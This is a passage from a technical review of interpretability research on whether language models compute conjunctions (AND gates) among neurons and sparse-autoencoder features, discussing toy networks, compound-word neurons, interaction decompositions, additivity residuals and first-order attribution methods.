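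These bounds allow a language model to compute many conjunctions, but they don't show that a trained model does. Finding an AND in a model's activations is only weak evidence that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues explain that suitable layers with random weights already make every pairwise AND readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could therefore find ANDs that the rest of the model doesn't use.

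### Whether training finds such circuits

Shi and colleagues review a dispute about a related task, in which a network must apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs using 50 hidden neurons. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that a trained network had a lower loss than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. They took this as evidence that the network computed more functions than it had neurons.

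Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to the experiment's design. The fixed random embedding mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others, and the trained network used this mixture. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. However, their curves come from single runs, and they have not fully explained how the network used the mixture.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the unmixed task with different losses. With squared error, the network again handled half of the inputs and dropped the others. With higher powers of the error, which penalize large mistakes more heavily, it spread the error evenly. Under a fourth-power loss, each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's activation pattern to the neurons of another input, the strongest output switched to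 the second input's output in every pair they tested.

This last result is good evidence that training can produce computation with shared neurons, though the functions were ReLUs of single inputs, not ANDs. Whether it does depends on the loss, and language models train on next-token prediction, which is neither of these losses. The toy experiments therefore don't settle whether language models learn this kind of computation.

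Other researchers have trained small networks directly on ANDs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) used the all-pairs task with too few neurons to give each pair its own. It reports dense circuits, whereas each neuron in the construction by Hänni and colleagues reads only a random subset of the inputs. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study of two-layer networks trained on formulas made of pairwise ANDs, in which the signs of the learned weights showed how the networks routed inputs to shared output channels. Networks can therefore learn to compute ANDs with shared neurons, but not necessarily in the way the theory proposes.

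### Neurons that respond to compound words

The clearest candidates for single-neuron AND gates in language models are neurons that detect compound words. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for neurons that respond to 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. A neuron for "social security" had to be active on that phrase but inactive on phrases that contained only one of the two words, such as "social media" or "national security". For each compound, the study found many single neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly.

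The test compares both words together with each word alone, which covers the cases that matter for an AND. But the researchers chose the 21 compounds because their words belong together, so we can't use the result to estimate what share of neurons act this way. The researchers also propose that early layers detect such phrases through combinations of many neurons, each of which responds to many unrelated things. If so, the conjunction is in the combination of neurons, as in the random construction, and counting single neurons would miss some conjunctions.

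*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) surveyed neurons more broadly. For each neuron in the lower half of a model, it counted how many different tokens were needed to account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations. In the largest models, one to five tokens were enough for a substantial proportion of the neurons. These could be simple token detectors, but a neuron for "social security" would also have a count of one, because the current token is always "security" when it is active. The count therefore doesn't show whether the current token alone is enough to activate a neuron. The study also counted longer sequences of tokens, but a sequence can accompany a neuron's activity even if some of its tokens aren't necessary to activate the neuron.

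### AND and OR interactions among words

Other research measures interactions among the words of a prompt. The experimenter masks every subset of words or phrases, records the model's score for a target output each time, and describes the scores as a sum of AND and OR terms. An AND term contributes when all its words are present, and an OR term contributes when at least one is. In 2023, *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* found that only a few interactions strongly influenced the output. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that an input usually yields 50 to 150 salient interactions.

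*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) proves that an AND-OR model can match the language model's output on every masked version of a prompt. AND terms alone, the Möbius coefficients, can already do this, so the informative finding is that most of the terms are close to zero. Ten phrases, for example, have 1,023 possible groups for each kind of term, so 150 salient terms would be a small fraction.

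The division between AND and OR is less certain, because the model's outputs alone don't determine it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For each masked version of the prompt, half of the output, plus an adjustable number, goes to the AND part, and the remainder goes to the OR part. Any choice of these numbers fits the outputs equally well, so the procedure uses the ones that minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the terms.

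A two-of-three gate shows that minimizing the total may not determine it either. Leaving the constant aside, each of these three descriptions is exact and has terms with a total absolute size of 5:

- an AND of weight 1 for each pair, and an AND of weight −2 for all three inputs
- an OR of weight 1 for each pair, and an OR of weight −2 for all three inputs
- a weight of 1 for each single input, and both an AND and an OR of weight −1 for all three inputs

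No other description has a smaller total, so the procedure could return any of these descriptions or a mixture of them. A count of 50 to 150 interactions is therefore not a count of gates. One threshold can produce several interaction terms, and masking whole words doesn't show where in the model the words interact.

### The additivity residual

Ma and colleagues' October 2026 experiments measure interactions among features most directly. They test coalitions of the 16 most active SAE features at one layer. The SAE additivity residual (SAR) is the share of the variance in the model's behaviour across these coalitions that a formula of a given order can't explain. A first-order SAR of 0.05 means that adding up the effects of individual features can explain at most 95% of the variance, whatever values those effects are given.

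A few gates with known answers help to interpret the number. A two-input AND equals 1 in one coalition out of four, so its variance is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. The best additive model predicts −¼ with neither input, ¼ with either one and ¾ with both. Each prediction is off by ¼, so the mean squared error is 1/16 and the residual is (1/16)/(3/16), or 1/3. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Behaviour | First-order residual | Residual after adding pairs |
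|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 |
| Two-input AND | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two-input OR | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two of three | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Three-input AND | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0 |

Even a pure AND of two inputs leaves only a third of its variance unexplained, and additive effects elsewhere dilute this further. Suppose that some of the 16 features form g separate two-input ANDs and the rest simply add up. If each AND changes the behaviour by as much as one additive feature does, the first-order residual is

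g/(64 − 5g).

This gives 0.017 for one AND, 0.037 for two, 0.061 for three and 0.091 for four. With eight ANDs, all 16 features belong to a gate and the residual is 1/3. A residual of a few per cent could therefore come from several complete conjunctions, or from a slight curvature in the model's response to all the features, with no complete conjunctions.

### Residuals in three language models

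The main experiments used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, with 1,000 prompts for each behaviour. Ma and colleagues fitted the formula to 256 of the 384 coalitions for each prompt and tested it on the other 128. They measured five of the behaviours as the difference between two logits, which avoids the false interactions that measuring accuracy can create. For factual statements, they used the logit of the correct answer. The table gives the median first-order residual.

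| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral-7B, layer 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Factual statements | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Greater-than comparison | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

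At these layers, first-order effects explain between 92% and 98% of the variance. The study covered 57 settings, including other layers and four smaller models, and the median residual was positive in all of them. This is expected, because the later layers are nonlinear and almost any nonlinearity makes the residual positive. Replacing the behaviour with a linear function of the activation reduced the residual to numerical zero, so the positive values are not an artefact of the calculation.

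The residual was often much larger at earlier layers. For factual statements in Llama-3.1 8B, it was 0.28 at layer 8 and 0.09 at layer 27. For the greater-than comparison in the same model, it was 0.32 at layer 8, close to the value for a pure two-input AND. In GPT-2 small, the residual for copying a name fell from 0.30 at layer 4 to 0.01 at layer 10. The residual fell in eight of nine comparisons between an early and a late layer in the three main models.

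One likely reason is that features removed at a late layer have fewer nonlinear steps between them and the output. The small values in the table therefore describe only the computation after those layers, not the whole model.

Pair terms recovered much of the missing structure, but the amount varied. They accounted for 83% of the first-order residual for factual statements in Mistral-7B, but only 28% for the greater-than comparison in Gemma-3 4B. The remainder in Gemma could come from threshold gates like the two-of-three gate, whose interactions don't appear in pairs. But estimates of the remainder are imprecise, and other kinds of nonlinearity could also produce it.

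Ma and colleagues also measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour on new coalitions. Adding pair terms raised the average from 0.9782 to 0.9959. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms gave worse rankings in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, so the improvement did not come just from a more flexible formula. Still, 0.9782 is high enough that a first-order explanation would usually be good enough for choosing which of these features to keep or remove.

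### Comparison with rotated features

The low residuals might reflect only the later layers, in which case any 16 directions would give residuals as low as those of SAE features. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 random mixtures of them, or rotations, which span the same subspace and add up to the same total. Random coalitions of the mixtures also produce altered activations with the same average and covariance as coalitions of the original features, so neither set produces larger changes on average.

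Individual SAE features had a lower median residual than random mixtures of them in all 18 combinations. The difference was large for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B (0.022 against 0.120) and negligible for the greater-than comparison in the same model (0.065 against 0.066). Individual features are therefore better units for an additive explanation, which supports using them in attribution.

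Some features contribute much more than others, which could explain part of the difference. If one feature supplies nearly all of the change, the behaviour depends on whether that feature is present, and a single number describes this exactly, however nonlinear the later layers are. The mixtures spread the same change over 16 on-or-off choices, so the same nonlinearity appears as an interaction. The lower residual for SAE features therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the features correspond to separate steps in the model's computation.

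### Combined steering

Interactions mattered more when Ma and colleagues added features to steer a model instead of removing active ones. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each applied at a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Adding pair terms lowered the residual from 0.64 at first order to 0.39 and raised rank fidelity from 0.5874 to 0.7790.

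The gain was uneven across the benchmark's 14 subjects. Adding pair terms raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry, but made the ranking slightly or moderately worse for economics, engineering, law and mathematics. Each subject had only 100 questions, so a formula with 137 coefficients may be fitting chance variation in which answers changed.

The larger residual doesn't show that steering directions form more conjunctions than active features do, because this experiment differs from the others in several ways. The directions act at different layers, so an early one changes the activations to which a later one is added. The output is also accuracy, which changes only when one answer overtakes another. The experiment gives a stronger reason to test steering directions in combination, since their separate effects predict the combined effect poorly.

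### What the residual leaves out

The residual does not measure gates before the chosen layer. If an AND gate has already turned a feature on, the experiment treats that feature as one player and does not separate the inputs it needed. For example, the lookup-table features for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku could have additive effects on later layers even though each one requires two particular digits. A residual of zero would mean only that the tested features combine additively from that layer onwards, and the model could still have used AND gates to compute them.

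An interaction between one of the 16 selected features and an unselected one also goes undetected, because it looks like an individual effect of the selected feature. In Gemma-3 1B, the residual for the greater-than comparison rose from 0.046 with the top 6 features to 0.087 with the top 20. It rose more slowly for the other two behaviours tested. We can't infer from these trends what the residual would be for the thousands of features that a prompt can activate.

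The residual also does not distinguish a conjunction from redundancy. It sums squared interactions, which removes their signs, so it is 1/3 for both AND and OR. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to look at the sign of each fitted pair term, which is itself an average over coalitions.

### Strong pairs that are not conjunctions

*Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) shows that the sign matters. It studies rows of an MLP's output matrix that have unusually large activations. Each row determines one entry of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. One of the paper's case studies is DNABERT-2, a model that reads DNA sequences.

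They weakened or removed combinations of ten such rows and predicted the increase in the model's loss. The table gives the share of variance that each formula explained on 20 new combinations.

| Intervention | Individual effects only | With all 45 pair terms |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the rows | 0.517 | 0.888 |
| Removing the rows | 0.581 | 0.790 |

Individual effects left over 40% of the variance unexplained, far more than in the late layers that Ma and colleagues studied. In the pair with the strongest interaction, removing one row raised the loss by 0.022 and removing the other by 0.006, but removing both raised it by 2.04. The rows were redundant, because either one alone was nearly enough to keep the loss low. A large gain from pair terms is therefore not, by itself, evidence of AND gates.

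Tzanakakis and colleagues also tested three rows in one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a text model. Removing row 227 alone raised the loss by 699%, row 161 by 287% and row 749 by 2%.

| Rows removed | Sum of the separate increases | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986% | 867% |
| 227 and 749 | 701% | 773% |
| 161 and 749 | 289% | 2% |

The first pair is slightly AND-like and the second slightly OR-like. The third is stranger, since removing row 161 is disastrous only if row 749 is still there, so the damage depends on the condition "749 *and not* 161". The researchers got the same values with separately written code, but they don't propose a mechanism. The two rows point in similar directions, which rules out the simplest explanation, that their outputs normally cancel.

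The case studies show that strong interactions of every sign can occur, even within one layer. They are weak evidence of how common such interactions are, because the researchers selected the rows for their extreme activations. Tzanakakis and colleagues describe the results as existence proofs for single models.

### Accurate first-order predictions

Some studies report that first-order methods work very well, which might suggest that conjunctions are rare. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) tested whether gradients predict the effect of removing a single SAE feature. Across GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1 8B, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91–97% of the cases where removal had any effect. Linear probes, which rely on how a feature's activity varies with the output across prompts, predicted the correct sign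 in only 17–35%.

This strongly supports using gradients to predict the direction of a single change's effect. But a conjunction can pass the same test, because the gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing any one input from a pure AND and fails only when two or more inputs change. Excluding cases with no effect also leaves out redundant features that change nothing when removed alone.

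The accuracy of a gradient's prediction also depends on the size of the change. In a steering experiment, Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the effects of small steps almost exactly. The predictions still had the right sign for nearly all features when the researchers added a feature's direction at its maximum observed activation. At five times that strength, the actual effect for most features differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. Extrapolating from small changes is therefore risky, but this result doesn't show which features interact.

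First-order methods can also find compact circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1 8B with a gradient method that freezes the nonlinearities. On subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly when the other neurons were held at their average activations.

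A neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two numbers, which is one kind of conjunction. Their method halves the gradient through the product, so each factor receives half of the credit. This makes the scores add up, and it matches the ½ and ½ that integrated gradients assigns to a two-input AND. The method can still find the right neurons, because both factors receive credit. But the test keeps all 200 neurons together, so its result would be the same whether they added up separate pieces of evidence or each needed the others. The success of first-order methods at finding important parts therefore doesn't rule out many conjunctions among those parts.

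### The missing census of feature gates

No published study appears to have counted how many of a transcoder's features act as AND gates. Existing results don't measure this. The addition features in Haiku show that such gates exist in a production model. The proportions of AND and OR edges found in GPT-2 small depend on the search method, and the 4.5% nonlinear share reported for OpenLLaMA-3B applies to a correction to a weakened dictionary.

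A first census would take little more computation than the attribution graphs themselves. A program could apply the margin test to each active feature on a large sample of prompts and count the edges that individually exceed the margin. It would have to do this after grouping similar source features and before pruning.

The result would still depend on what is counted. Most features receive input from the token embeddings, and an edge from the current token will often exceed the margin along with an edge from some more general feature. Counting every such case would make conjunctions look very common, but many would show little more than that the feature needs its usual input in a suitable context. A useful census would therefore report which kinds of source are jointly necessary and how often the same combination recurs across prompts. It would also need to test a sample of the transcoder's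 gates in the original model, since a transcoder can imitate an MLP's output with gates that the MLP doesn't have.
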